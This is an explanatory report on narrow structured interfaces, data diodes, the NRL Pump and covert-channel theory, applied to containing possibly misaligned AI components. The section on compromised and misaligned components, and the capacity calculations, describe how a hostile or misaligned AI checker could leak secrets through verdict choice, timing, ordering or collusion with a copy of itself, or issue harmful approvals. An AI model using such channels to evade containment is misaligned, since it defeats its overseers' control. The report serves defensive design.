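# Narrow structured interfaces for containing AI components

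## Security domains, information flow and what an interface can limit

A narrow structured interface connects two parts of a computer system and passes only messages of a fixed form, such as a yes or a no, a number within a range, or an item from a short list. A schema defines this form by listing the fields and values a message may contain. The interface checks each message against the schema and blocks any that does not fit. Defence and intelligence agencies have long used such interfaces to connect networks that hold secrets to networks that do not. AI developers now also use them between language models and around their most capable models. In both settings, the designer assumes that the component behind the interface (a program, a model or a whole network) may go wrong, and tries to limit how much harm gets through.

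Most of the theory for judging what an interface can limit comes from work in the 1970s and early 1980s, much of it for the US military. It is still the clearest account of what a boundary can and cannot do.

### Two networks and two opposite rules

In US government usage, a security domain operates at one security level, implements one security policy and has one authority in charge of it. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* (Adam, 2024) sets out this usage for the Defense Department. The American military's unclassified network (NIPRNet), its Secret network (SIPRNet) and the Top Secret network JWICS are three separate domains. The data bus inside a vehicle is also a domain. When two domains meet, the more sensitive or trusted one is called the high side and the other the low side. These terms are relative, so SIPRNet is high to NIPRNet and low to JWICS.

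Suppose an air base runs two networks. Contractors file delivery requests on the low network, and planners keep the secret mission schedule on the high network. A program on the high network, the checker, compares each request with the schedule and sends back one of three verdicts: approve, refuse or hold. Only requests and verdicts cross between the networks.

The oldest formal rules for such a set-up concern secrecy. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) began a mathematical treatment of computer security that led to two rules, now called the Bell-LaPadula rules. The first, "no read up", lets a program s read an object o only if L(o) ≤ L(s), where L(x) is the secrecy level of x. The second, "no write down", lets s write to o only if L(s) ≤ L(o).

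"No write down" adds a new rule to "no read up", which already applied to paper documents. The new rule exists because people run programs they did not write. A planner who is allowed to see the schedule might unknowingly start a program with hidden code that copies the schedule to a file the contractors can open. This breaks no rule about reading, but forbidding the program to write downward blocks the copy, regardless of who wrote the program or what it is for.

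Together, the two rules prevent data from moving to a lower level. If a program moves data from object A to object B, the reading rule requires L(A) ≤ L(program) and the writing rule requires L(program) ≤ L(B), so L(A) ≤ L(B). Because this holds for every step, data can't move down through a chain of steps either.

Besides secrecy, the air base's planners need to know that nobody has tampered with the schedule. *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), by Kenneth Biba of the American research contractor MITRE, addresses this problem, and its strict policy reverses the secrecy rules. If I(x) is how far x can be trusted, a program s may read an object o only if I(s) ≤ I(o), and may write to it only if I(o) ≤ I(s). The program cannot read down, because bad data would contaminate it, or write up, because it would contaminate the data. The same chain argument shows that untrustworthy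 material never reaches a more trusted level.

MITRE gives the example of a database of transport routes that everybody should be able to read but almost nobody should be able to change, since military logistics would depend on it in an emergency. A single label cannot express both requirements. Ray (2018) points out in lecture slides at Colorado State University that if one label serves for both secrecy and integrity, the two sets of rules together prevent any information from moving between levels. Everything therefore needs two independent labels, one for secrecy and one for integrity.

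Even with independent labels for confidentiality and integrity, the air base's checker can't do its ordinary job of reading contractors' requests and returning verdicts without breaking the rules. Bell-LaPadula forbids it to send a verdict down because it has read the secret schedule. Strict Biba forbids it to read the requests because they have low integrity and the schedule needs high integrity.

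MITRE also describes a looser policy that restricts only writing, so programs may read material of any integrity. This makes systems far more usable, but each program must itself check any lower-integrity material it reads, and someone must verify that it does so properly. Microsoft made a similar choice in Windows, which by default stops a low-integrity browser from altering more trusted files but lets trusted programs read what the browser downloaded.

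### The part that has to work

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, examined why the computers of the day could not enforce security rules well enough to serve users with different clearances safely. Their operating systems had more than 100,000 instructions, nearly all of which ran with complete control of the machine, so a single flaw could expose all the data on it. Testing could not show that such a system was secure because there was too much to test.

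The proposed answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson required that nobody be able to tamper with a working version, that no access be able to bypass it, and that it be small enough for people to analyse and test until they are sure it is correct.

Engineers later adopted the term trusted computing base for the hardware, software and, in some definitions, operators whose failure could break the security policy. The aim is to keep this set small. Much of the case for narrow interfaces depends on Anderson's third condition, that the mechanism be small enough to verify. A person can exhaustively check a device that admits only three possible messages, but not one that must decide whether a paragraph of English contains a secret. Everything used to make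 that decision also becomes part of the trusted computing base.

Even a correct monitor guards only the routes its designers thought of. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data and be certain that it would not pass the data to the program's owner. Blocking files and messages was not enough, because a program also affects the load on the machine, which another program can observe. Lampson called a path that nobody intended for carrying information a covert channel. The standard example is a timing channel, which Shmatikov describes in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security* as carrying information in when something happens rather than in what happens.

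In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen recalls proving that an experimental security kernel, the core of an operating system, satisfied the Bell-LaPadula model. The kernel's designer then explained that a high program could still signal to a low one by using up a shared disk quota. The proof was sound, but it covered only reading and writing files, not the use of a disk quota.

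Lampson also identified a leak through a legitimate channel. The owner of the hired program must receive a bill, and the program could encode private data in the amount. Lampson argued that restricting the form of the bill would reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits"; eliminating it takes much more drastic measures. The restricted bill is a simple, early example of a narrow structured interface. Security researchers now treat the hidden use of permitted messages as a separate problem, called information hiding or steganography. It requires no flaw in the boundary, because every message that crosses is valid.

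### Noninterference, and why useful systems break it

The disk quota example suggests that a definition of security should not list forbidden routes. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) instead defines one group of users as noninterfering with another if what the first group does has no effect on what the second can see.

The formal version treats the system as a machine that receives a sequence w of commands from various users. Let out(w, u) be what user u sees after the whole sequence, and let purge(w) be the same sequence with every command from the high users deleted. High does not interfere with low if, for every possible sequence w and every low user u,

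out(w, u) = out(purge(w), u).

The contractors' screens must look exactly the same even if everything the planners ever did is deleted. The disk quota fails this test because the low user sees "disk full" in one history and not in the other. Timing also fails if the model counts when a reply arrives as part of what the user sees. If the model leaves time out, the proof does not cover timing. The definition is strong enough that researchers now prove theorems of this form about software that runs AI agents.

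Noninterference has limits. Goguen and Meseguer set aside the case in which someone infers a secret by combining pieces of permitted information, and a stream of small permitted answers creates opportunities for this kind of inference. The property also may not hold when engineers connect systems. Two components can each satisfy it alone but leak information once the output of one feeds back into the other.

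The larger difficulty is that useful systems violate it by design. *Measuring Information Leakage using Gain Functions* (Chatzikokolakis, Alvim and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a login program, which reveals a little about the right password when it rejects a wrong one. The air base's checker also reveals information, because its verdicts have to depend on the secret schedule to be useful.

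Real systems make exceptions to strict information-flow rules. Declassification releases something that depends on secrets, and endorsement accepts untrusted material as fit for use. The checker does both, one in each direction. A classic example of declassification is an intelligence analyst editing a Top Secret report down to a Secret one, which requires a word processor with permission to write to a lower classification level.

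The models don't show how to make such exceptions safely. McLean (1987) illustrated this with an imaginary System Z, which satisfies the Bell-LaPadula definition of a secure system yet gives every subject access to every object by relabelling them. Bell replied that the model never permitted changing labels, and later versions add a condition on when labels may change. That condition fixes the mathematics but doesn't determine which relabellings are harmless, which anyone who declassifies has to decide.

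Builders put the exceptions into "trusted processes" exempt from the rules, and the trusted computing base grew as more software needed the exemption. Goguen and Meseguer thought it "unnecessarily dangerous" to admit subsystems that may do anything, and wanted each one to have a precise policy and a proof that it follows it. *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) suggested a suitable architecture, which treats a secure system as physically separate parts with trusted functions mediating between them. Rushby and Randell (1983) argued that separation and mediation are different jobs and that many earlier designs were wrong to give both to one security kernel.

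Hardware can do some of the separating. A data diode, for instance, carries data in only one direction. A schema helps with mediation by setting a precise policy, such as "This program may send down one of three words per request, and nothing else", which a very small device can enforce.

### Counting what a message can carry

If some leakage is unavoidable, the natural step is to measure it. In *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, Smith writes that quantitative theories of information flow are attractive because they let us relax noninterference and tolerate the "small" leaks that are necessary in practice.

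A structured message consisting of one field with n allowed values can distinguish at most n situations, so it can carry at most log2 n bits. A sequence of m such messages can take n^m forms, so it can carry at most log2(n^m) = m × log2 n bits.

The checker's verdict has three possible values, so each one carries at most log2 3, or about 1.58 bits. Over 10,000 requests that comes to 15,850 bits, which is just under 2 kilobytes, or roughly a page of plain text. If an engineer adds a 64-character comment field, each comment can carry as much as 265 verdicts, because standard ASCII has 95 printable characters and 64 × log2 95 is about 420 bits. With a comment in all 10,000 replies, the limit rises from 2 kilobytes to more than 500.

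The bound is a worst case and holds however clever the sender is. If an honest checker approves 98 per cent of requests and splits the rest evenly between "refuse" and "hold", its verdicts carry about 0.16 bits each on average, because the contractors could have guessed most of them. A checker under hostile control need not keep to those proportions, so a designer who wants a guarantee has to assume the full 1.58 bits per verdict.

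Whether 2 kilobytes is small depends on the secret. It is a negligible fraction of an archive of satellite photographs, but 162 verdicts are enough to leak a 256-bit encryption key. Millen made the same complaint about the official American guidance on covert channels, which treated 100 bits per second as a high rate. Even at one bit per second, a 512-bit key leaks in under nine minutes. A limit on each message therefore protects very little without a limit on the number of messages.

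The formula also counts only the contents of the fields, but the low side can see whether, when and in what order the checker answers. If the checker may stay silent, silence is a fourth value and the limit rises to 2 bits per request. If it can choose when to answer, and an observer can distinguish a thousand different delays, the delay alone can carry almost 10 bits, six times as much as the verdict. If it can answer a batch of 100 requests in any order, the order can carry about 525 bits, while the 100 verdicts together carry 158.

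Real timing channels are noisy and fall short of such figures, but the schema can still account for the smallest part of the leak. For the simple formula to hold, the designer also has to ensure that every request gets exactly one reply, in order of arrival and on a set schedule. Even the timing of acknowledgements in ordinary network protocols can carry information. Lampson foresaw that controlling all this could be inefficient, since it might mean slowing the program down or generating unnecessary disk activity. He offered a bound on the capacity of covert channels as a less demanding alternative for a customer who could accept some leakage.

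### Compromised components and misaligned ones

The checker might turn hostile for two reasons. It may be compromised, meaning that an outsider controls it through a software flaw or, if it is a language model, through instructions hidden in text it was given to read. Or it may be misaligned, meaning that it is an AI component pursuing aims its developers did not intend, with no attacker involved.

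The early literature has only a rough counterpart to this distinction. MITRE separated external threats, where one subsystem corrupts another by supplying false data or altering its code, from internal ones, where the subsystem is itself malicious "or, more likely, incorrect". Access rules could deal with external threats but generally not internal ones, which MITRE left to program verification, or proving before use that the code does what it should. Nobody can yet verify the aims of a large language model in this way.

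This difference affects where a narrow interface helps. An attacker has to get instructions to the checker, and if contractors' requests consist of a part number, a quantity and a date, they leave very little room to hide any. A strict schema on the upward path may therefore prevent the compromise altogether. The same schema does nothing about a checker whose aims went wrong during training, since that checker needs no outside message to start misbehaving.

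On the downward path, the capacity bound applies equally to a component taken over by an outsider and to a misaligned one, because it doesn't depend on motive. But a covert message is useful only to a receiver who can decode it. An outsider can arrange for such a receiver, whereas a misaligned component would need a counterpart on the low side, perhaps another copy of the same model.

Bits are a reasonable measure of how much secret information can leave through an interface, but a poor measure of how much harmful influence a message can have on the system that receives it. A three-value verdict can trigger at most three reactions, so a hostile checker cannot make the contractors' software do something that no verdict calls for. But one of the three values is "approve", and one false approval can put the wrong truck on the runway. Reducing capacity does not prevent this unless it removes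 "approve" altogether. Otherwise, something else has to confirm the approval before anyone acts.

In 1973, Lampson made nearly the same distinction between a service program that leaks its customer's data and one that does not perform as advertised. He thought certifying the program was the only general technical remedy for bad performance. Bad performance at least produces wrong outputs that the customer can use as evidence, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign.

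## Data diodes

The air base's checker needs traffic in both directions, but many connections need only one. Planners can receive weather data from a public network without sending anything back, and a power station can report turbine temperatures to head office without receiving commands from it. In such cases a designer can install a data diode, which lets data through in only one direction. The capacity in the other direction is zero bits, however many messages somebody tries to send.

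### How the hardware works

An ordinary fibre-optic link has two strands of glass, one for each direction. Each strand has a light source at the sending end and a light detector at the receiving end. A data diode keeps only the strand that runs from the sender to the receiver.

Story and den Besten (2026), in *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, built a data diode from parts that cost about $70 in spring 2025. They used two media converters, which turn the electrical signals of a network cable into light and back, and a splitter, which divides one beam of light into two. Light from the sending converter enters the splitter. One output of the splitter leads to the receiving converter, which is connected to the receiving computer. The other output loops back to the sending converter, because Ethernet equipment negotiates the settings of a link before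 it sends data, and the negotiation fails if no light comes in. The receiving converter has its own light source, but no fibre runs from it, and Story and den Besten covered the port with electrical tape.

Some commercial diodes cost more than $100,000. The Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode, made in the Dutch city of Delft, has a detector and a light source in one aluminium case. The detector turns light from the sending network into an electrical signal, and the light source turns the signal back into light for the receiving network. The port on the receiving side can't take in light. *Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode Security Target* (van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh, 2023) states that the device contains no software, firmware, programmable logic or memory, and that nobody can change what it does after manufacture.

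A firewall can also restrict traffic to one direction, but it does so in software. Story and den Besten point out that an attacker who exploits a flaw in that software could change the rules. A "one-way" firewall rule usually controls who may open a connection, and the firewall then lets the replies through. The Danish manufacturer Arbit adds, in *Arbit Data Diode 10GbE Security Target Lite* (2025), that firewalls don't stop unwanted information from being hidden in permitted traffic. A diode lets no replies through, so nothing can be hidden in them, and an attacker can't add the missing light source by sending a message.

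A data diode's guarantee is close to noninterference as Goguen and Meseguer defined it. If the diode is the only link between two networks, nothing that happens on the receiving network changes the content or timing of what can be observed on the sending network. This holds even if an attacker controls every computer on both sides.

### Keeping secrets in and attacks out

Which network a diode protects, and from what, depends on which way round the owner installs it.

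A diode that passes data from the low side to the high side keeps secrets in, even if malicious code takes over the high side. Route Fifty's *Network security's one-way data street* (2005) described a $30,000 Tenix diode that let analysts move material from the American military's unclassified network to its Secret one for use in reports. Van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh list other material that can travel this way, including emails, software updates and the telephone traffic that operators intercept for the police. Bell-LaPadula permits all of these transfers because information only moves up.

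A misaligned AI model on the receiving side of a diode can't leak anything back through it, but nobody on the sending side can use its answers. If the model is on the sending side, the diode doesn't limit what it sends.

A diode that only lets data flow out of a plant keeps attacks from coming in. Arbit's example is a nuclear plant that exports its logs to an outside analyst. The plant is the more trusted side, and Biba's integrity rules permit data to flow from more trusted places to less trusted ones. Nothing on the analyst's network can influence the plant. The logs are exposed to that network, so this arrangement suits data that the owner is willing to release.

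Industrial plants have a particular need for such protection because much of their equipment is old and hard to update. In January 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and agencies from six other countries published guidance for such plants, *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*. It recommends that plants only send data outward, where possible. The simplest way to do this is with one-way protocols and network rules. For high-threat environments, the NCSC suggests considering hardware such as a diode, because a configuration mistake can't reopen a diode's return direction. The guidance sets goals rather than minimum requirements.

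Many plants keep a historian, a database that records measurements from the equipment. One design that NCSC recommends copies this data over a one-way link to a second historian in a buffer network between the plant and the office. Office staff then query the copy, so their queries never reach the plant.

If attackers have broken into a connected system, the operator may need to cut the plant off from everything outside. NCSC notes that diode links may be able to stay up during this isolation, so engineers elsewhere can still see what the plant is doing. The incoming readings may need extra checks to confirm that they fall within expected ranges.

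### Working without replies

Most network software depends on replies. Web browsing, file transfer and email usually run over TCP. In this protocol, the two machines exchange messages to set up a connection before sending any data, and the receiver then acknowledges what arrives. A diode blocks the replies, so the connection could never open.

Installations therefore put a server on each side of the diode. The sending server accepts an ordinary connection, responds in place of the recipient and repackages the content as one-way packets. The receiving server collects the packets and opens a new ordinary connection to the real destination. Story and den Besten give an example with MQTT, a protocol that many sensors use to publish readings. A program on the factory network subscribes to all the readings and sends them through the diode, and a second program republishes them on the business network.

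A worse problem is packet loss. In an ordinary transfer the receiver can request missing packets again, but a diode blocks the request, so the sender can't detect the loss. (The US Naval Research Laboratory's Pump, described in the next section, keeps a controlled return path for this reason.) The software has to lose as few packets as possible and send enough extra data to recover the rest.

Story and den Besten measured how well free software does this. They connected two small Linux PCs, and later two Mac minis, with their $70 diode. In each trial they sent one gigabit (125 megabytes) of random data and compared checksums to see whether it had arrived intact. They ran 10,000 trials for each combination of settings, mostly with settings that need no administrator rights.

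On Linux, 99.99 per cent of the packet loss happened because the receiving program was too slow. Arriving packets wait in a buffer until the program reads them, and Linux limits this buffer to 213 kilobytes by default. At a gigabit per second, that much data arrives in less than two milliseconds. If the program stops reading for longer than that, perhaps because it is writing out earlier data, the buffer overflows and the computer discards a run of packets. Losses from all other causes, including the optical fibre, came to about one packet in 50 million.

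The most effective remedy for failed transfers was to have one part of the program read from the network while another part wrote the data out. With a limit of 500 megabits per second, a test program that alternated between the two jobs completed only 32.62 per cent of its transfers, but it completed all of them when the jobs were separated. Slowing down was not a dependable remedy, though earlier work had recommended it. At full speed, the alternating program completed 99.61 per cent of its transfers. Larger packets helped on Linux but sometimes hurt on the Macs, where a larger buffer made the biggest difference.

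Netcat, a basic tool that comes with Ubuntu Linux, has no protection against loss, and 93.89 per cent of its transfers succeeded. UDPcast and lidi add repair data, which the receiver can use to reconstruct missing packets. Both were reliable only with more repair data than their default settings provide. Story and den Besten wrote their own program, pydiode, which sends the data in blocks of 100 packets and by default sends each block twice. Packets tend to disappear in clusters, so the second copy has to come some distance after the first.

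The table gives the fastest Linux settings with which Story and den Besten saw no failures.

| Program | Settings | Average time for one gigabit |
|---|---|---|
| lidi | Repair data equal to 50% of the original | 1.61 s |
| pydiode | Each block sent twice, no speed limit | 2.35 s |
| Test program | Largest packets, separate writing, 500 Mbit/s | 2.45 s |
| UDPcast | 32 repair packets for every 128 data packets, 750 Mbit/s | 3.98 s |
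| netcat | No reliable setting | n/a |

A setting that succeeds 10,000 times in a row could still, statistically, have a failure rate of up to about 3 in 10,000. For a plant that sends one such transfer a minute, that would mean a failure every two or three days. One setting of the test program succeeded 10,000 times in one experiment and failed once in another. The Mac minis also crashed after 35 to 71 hours of continuous sending, apparently because of a fault in the operating system. It is unclear whether expensive products are more reliable, because their makers don't publish reliability figures.

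### What the certificates cover

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating security products. The manufacturer writes a security target, which states what the product does and under what assumptions, and an independent laboratory checks it. Assurance levels run from EAL1 to EAL7. At EAL7, the evidence includes a formal model of the security policy. The level measures how thoroughly the laboratory checked the manufacturer's claims, not how much those claims cover.

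The Fort Fox diode is certified at EAL7 with two additional requirements, one of them about how the manufacturer handles flaws. The certified claim is that information may flow from the sending side to the receiving side but may not flow back. Ton's *Certification Report Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode FFHDD3_1/10* (2023) records that the evaluators spent ten days testing whether any signal from the receiving network could reach the device's other connections, including its power supply. TrustCB's *Certificate* (2025), reissued in December of that year to correct the company's name to Sentyron, is valid until September 2028.

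In February 2026, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, BSI (2026), certified the Arbit diode, also at EAL7 with one addition. The certificate is valid until February 2031. The device is a small module that plugs into the receiving equipment, and its sender-facing port can detect light but not emit it. The evaluated claim is again that nothing can travel from the output back to the input. It explicitly excludes whether data sent in the permitted direction arrives, so the certificate does not cover the reliability that Story and den Besten measured.

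Few kinds of security product are simple enough for this treatment. A device with two ports, a power supply and no software comes close to Anderson's ideal of a mechanism that can be analysed completely. The online certificate catalogue sec-certs lists a certificate at the top level, EAL7, for the Tenix diode as early as 2005. That certificate expired in 2012.

A certificate alone doesn't settle whether an organisation may use the device. Under the main international agreement, other countries recognise these evaluations only up to EAL2, plus the requirements on fixing flaws. A European agreement extends recognition to EAL4. National authorities then give their own approval. In April 2026, the Danish Defence Intelligence Service's *Approval of Data Diode 10GbE, Standard, Core and Ruggedized variants* cleared Arbit's diodes for systems holding material up to Cosmic Top Secret, NATO's highest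 classification. Even so, *Arbit Data Diode 10GbE*, an entry in NATO's product catalogue, requires a separate security accreditation for every installation.

### Harmful data and second connections

A data diode doesn't filter content. If an air base receives emails and software updates through a diode, it may also receive malicious code. The code can't send the base's mission schedule back through the diode, but it can delete or falsify it.

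Such an attack would reach the receiving server first, so the size of that server's software matters. Story and den Besten counted 1,887 lines of code in pydiode and 7,709 in UDPcast. Lidi, the fastest of the three, has 3,592 lines of its own but relies on third-party code that adds 887,355 more. A flaw in any of this code might give an attacker control of the server, but it can't reverse the diode.

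NCSC therefore distinguishes a diode from a full cross-domain solution. It doesn't count an arrangement as cross-domain if untrusted content comes through a diode and software on the trusted side then tries to make it safe. It expects hardware to at least check the structure of the content before any software reads it. Guards, which a later section covers, check content.

NCSC calls it an "anti-pattern" to get two-way communication by installing two diodes, one in each direction, when software on the trusted side processes the untrusted content and manages both flows. An attacker who takes over that software has a way in and a way out, even though each diode still works perfectly. The air base's checker would have this weakness if its designers simply gave it one diode for requests and another for verdicts.

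The Fort Fox certificate excludes that arrangement by assuming that the only connection between the two networks is one or more of these diodes, all pointing the same way. It also assumes that the owner physically protects the device and that nobody on the receiving network can control its power supply, since switching the device on and off would send a signal. For this reason, Ton describes the diode as "critically dependent" on its surroundings.

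The first assumption is easy to break for ordinary practical reasons. Story and den Besten connected their two test computers with a normal network cable as well as the diode, so that the sender could control the receiver and run thousands of trials automatically. This was harmless in a laboratory, but in a plant, a supplier's remote maintenance link could also let data bypass the diode, even if the diode itself worked as certified.

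## The Naval Research Laboratory Pump

A data diode gives the sender no confirmation that a message arrived, which some systems can't tolerate. If a database on a secret network has to match one on an open network, a single lost update can leave them different without anyone on the open network knowing. The US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) began work on the Pump in 1993 to deal with this problem. The Pump carries messages from the open network (the low side) to the secret network (the high side) and sends acknowledgements back. Hostile code on the high side could use the timing of acknowledgements to signal to the low side, so the Pump removes most of the high side's control over that timing.

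### Why acknowledgements leak

Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, give the example of a payroll program. Employees' hours are low data, and their pay is high data. Each week the program sends the high side a request to calculate everyone's pay, then resets the hours to zero. An ordinary program would wait for confirmation before the reset. If the security rules forbid any reply from the high side, the program has to reset the hours without confirmation that the calculation succeeded. Other researchers had proposed keeping old copies of the hours for the high side to read later. But storage is limited, so the low side would eventually have to delete copies that the high side might not have used.

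Bell-LaPadula allows two ways of moving data upward. The high side can read from the low side's memory, or the low side can write blindly into the high side's. Kang and Moskowitz (1993), in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, found both unreliable. If the high side crashes, the low side doesn't detect the crash and keeps sending, and messages may be lost before the high side reads them.

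Acknowledgements solve this problem but create a timing channel, even if they are all identical, because the high side decides when to send each one.

A buffer between the two sides removes part of the problem. It stores each message and acknowledges it immediately, so the high side cannot influence the timing while the buffer has space. Once the buffer is full, the low side has to wait until the high side takes a message out, so the high side controls the timing again. This can happen only if the high side is the slowest part of the system.

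### The buffer, the average and the random delay

In the 1993 design, a trusted process on the low side of the Pump puts each message into the buffer and acknowledges it. Another trusted process forwards messages to the high side and deletes each one only after the high side has confirmed it. Messages are numbered, and the buffer can use storage that survives a power failure, so after a crash the Pump can resend missing messages and recognise duplicates.

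The sender waits for each acknowledgement before sending the next message, so the Pump can slow the sender down by delaying acknowledgements. It keeps a moving average of how long the high side took to confirm the last m messages, and its delays are meant to make the low side wait equally long on average. Kang and Moskowitz wanted the Pump to be both secure and usable. A longer wait would leave the high side idle, and a shorter one would fill the buffer and open the timing channel.

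The Pump adds a random delay to each acknowledgement, with an average length of

average delay = H − O − εs.

Here H is the moving average of the high side's response times, and O is the fixed overhead of sending a message and getting an acknowledgement. The last term allows for the time the low side already spends waiting for buffer space, where ε is the probability that the buffer is full and s is the average wait when it is.

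Suppose the air base from the earlier example uses a Pump to copy contractors' delivery records to the planners' network. The planners' database took an average of 50 milliseconds to confirm each of the last 100 records, the overhead is 10 milliseconds, and the buffer is almost never full. The random delay should then average 50 − 10 − 0 = 40 milliseconds. For the next record, the Pump draws a delay of 28 milliseconds, so the contractors' database receives its acknowledgement after 38 milliseconds. Another record might take much longer, but the average time to acknowledgement is 50 milliseconds.

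Suppose hostile code on the planners' network holds back one confirmation for an extra second. The moving average covers 100 responses, so it rises by only 10 milliseconds, and the average random delay goes from 40 to 50 milliseconds. The contractors' side would have to detect that change among delays that typically vary by about 50 milliseconds.

The Pump draws its delays from an exponential distribution, in which short delays are common and long ones increasingly rare. If the average is 40 milliseconds, half the delays are shorter than 28 milliseconds and one in 20 is longer than 120. Kang and Moskowitz chose this distribution partly because it has no upper limit. If random delays could never exceed 80 milliseconds, any longer wait would be a clear signal from the high side. A real device needs a cut-off, but the designer can set it very high.

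### How much can still leak

Kang and Moskowitz calculated that without the random delay, the worst-case leak is 1/O bits per unit of time, where O is the overhead. If time is divided into steps of length O, an acknowledgement either arrives or doesn't in each step, so each step carries at most one bit. An overhead of 10 milliseconds gives 100 bits per second. This calculation assumes that the high side can only vary its timing in whole steps. If the low side can distinguish finer differences, the limit is higher.

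With the random delay, their bound falls to 1/(n × O), where n is the number of messages the buffer can hold. A buffer for 100 messages would reduce a bound of 100 bits per second to one. The bound falls because hostile code can't send a clear signal without first changing the moving average or filling the buffer, which takes time and slows down everything it sends afterwards. The analysis assumes that hostile code on both sides is working together.

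Kang and Moskowitz did not prove the bound with random delays. They considered three strategies that hostile code might use, but a full analysis of one was too complicated, so they offered the bound for that case as their judgement. They also had not yet run the simulations they planned. Later work also studied the question, including *Characterizing the Efficacy of the NRL Network Pump*, which models the Pump as a communication channel.

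A designer can reduce the leak by making the buffer larger. But the bound requires the moving average to cover at least as many messages as the buffer holds, and a longer average adapts more slowly when the workload changes. The designer can also double the average delay when the buffer is 80 per cent full and triple it at 90 per cent. This makes signalling harder, but honest senders also wait longer at busy times.

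In normal use, the Pump slows communication very little, because the high side is the bottleneck and a faster sender would only fill the buffer. Noise can slow other systems much more. Moskowitz and Kang describe a shared database in which 15 users must all approve an update, so one hostile user can signal by refusing. The system could hide such signals by making refusals more common. If each user refuses with probability p, an update needs 1/(1 − p)^15 attempts on average, which is about five if p is 10 per cent and about 640 if p is 35 per cent.

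### Acceptable rates and short secrets

The US Department of Defense (1985) published guidance on covert channels in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, usually called the Orange Book. Gligor (1993) explains in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* that developers seeking one of the top three ratings had to look for covert channels, estimate how much information each could carry and deal with them under a defined policy.

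The Orange Book's section *A Guideline on Covert Channels* classes covert channel rates above 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. A system hardly deserved to be called secure if it could leak secrets as fast as a common device produced output. Rates below one bit per second were acceptable in most settings. Designers could rarely remove such slow channels without great expense, and the usual remedies also slowed the system for honest users. Wherever possible, the system should be able to record the use of any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds, so that administrators could detect serious leaks.

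Millen objected to these thresholds because they reflect the speed of terminals and the cost of repairs rather than the value of any particular secret.

A system could also meet the guideline by limiting how often it sends acknowledgements. Kang and Moskowitz rejected this for busy connections because it would limit legitimate messages too.

Moskowitz and Kang had a more basic objection to judging a channel by its capacity, which is a long-run average. They imagined a channel that sends its first bit in one tick of a clock, its second in two ticks, its third in four, and so on, doubling each time. Sending n bits takes 2^n − 1 ticks, so the average rate is

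n / (2^n − 1),

which approaches zero as n grows. The capacity of this channel is therefore zero. Yet it delivers four bits in 15 ticks without a single error, and four bits are enough to reveal which of 16 airfields a mission will use. A channel that sent 100 bits in the first tick and only noise afterwards would have zero capacity too.

Moskowitz and Kang proposed a "small message criterion" to use alongside capacity. Each system's owner would specify the shortest message that matters, how quickly it would have to get out to do harm, and how accurately it would have to arrive. A ten-bit secret that is worthless by tomorrow might need protection for only a day, whereas a key used for years needs much more. They argued that the Pump makes it hard to send even a very short message quickly, but gave no separate figure for this.

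They concluded more broadly that practical high-security systems can never eliminate covert channels completely. In a technical note, Australia's DST Group, a defence research organisation, calls it reasonable to argue that eliminating them completely would carry significant operational costs.

### From an algorithm to a device

*A network pump* (Kang, Moskowitz and Lee, 1996) extended the design to networks with many senders and receivers, where the Pump also has to share its capacity fairly and prevent one connection from blocking the rest.

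Kang, Moore and Moskowitz (1997), in *Design and Assurance Strategy for the NRL Pump*, describe how they planned to show that the Pump was trustworthy. Ordinary applications connect to it through wrappers, programs that translate between the application and the Pump. The wrappers aren't part of the trusted computing base for secrecy, so engineers can change them without weakening that protection. Inside the Pump, one process handles the high side and another handles the low side. During normal operation, these processes never communicate directly and share only the buffer, a count of its contents and the moving average. The designers kept error recovery to a minimum because more elaborate software would be harder to check. They planned to use formal proofs for some parts and thorough testing for others.

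Making the Pump reliable created some leaks that the 1993 bound didn't cover. The Pump tells the low side when a connection fails, so hostile code on the high side can signal by causing failures. To limit this, Kang and colleagues set a minimum time before a connection can reopen and recorded connections that fail often. They estimated the remaining leak at roughly one bit per connection per interval. With 20 connections and a ten-minute minimum, that would average one bit every 30 seconds, below the Orange Book's threshold for recording. But a 20-bit message could still get out within ten minutes.

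The Pump suits fewer applications than an ordinary network link because the low side gets so little information back. It could deliver the contractors' requests to the air base's checker, but it couldn't return the checker's verdicts. It also accepts data of any kind from the low side, so, like a diode, it doesn't protect the high side from harmful content.

NRL completed a hardware version in January 2004. In *The Pump*, a talk about the project's first ten years, Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck reported that the Navy had accredited the device, that about 60 were in use and that defence customers paid $3,000 for one. It has separate processors for the low and high sides, and a backup battery gives it time to save undelivered messages if the power fails.

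### The Royal Air Force's stores system

Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) used a pump in its Logistics Information Technology System, a £500 million project from 1989 to 1999. The project aimed to manage supplies for the RAF's 80 bases in a single system. Jet fuel and boot polish were classified Restricted, a fairly low level, while special stores such as nuclear bombs were Secret. The first version therefore had two separate databases, with a pump between them.

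The project became notorious for rising costs as its requirements kept changing. After the Cold War ended, Britain relaxed its classification rules, and almost all the information that was still Secret turned out to hardly ever change. Much of it was material like the operating manuals for nuclear bombs in long-term storage. To save money, the RAF put the Secret information on a CD and locked it in a safe.

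This history isn't evidence that the pump failed, though it sometimes serves as a warning about the cost of systems that handle several levels of secrecy. The costs rose because the requirements changed, and the RAF gave up the live connection because it no longer needed one. The project also doesn't show that the pump kept secrets in, since a leak through the timing of acknowledgements would have left no trace in either database. It ended more than four years before NRL finished its hardware version of the pump, so it reveals little about how well that device works.

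## Cross-domain guards and their certification

Diodes and the Pump control which way data moves, but they accept data of any kind. A guard checks the content of each message against a set of rules before passing it on. The air base could use one to pass contractors' requests up and the checker's verdicts down while blocking everything else.

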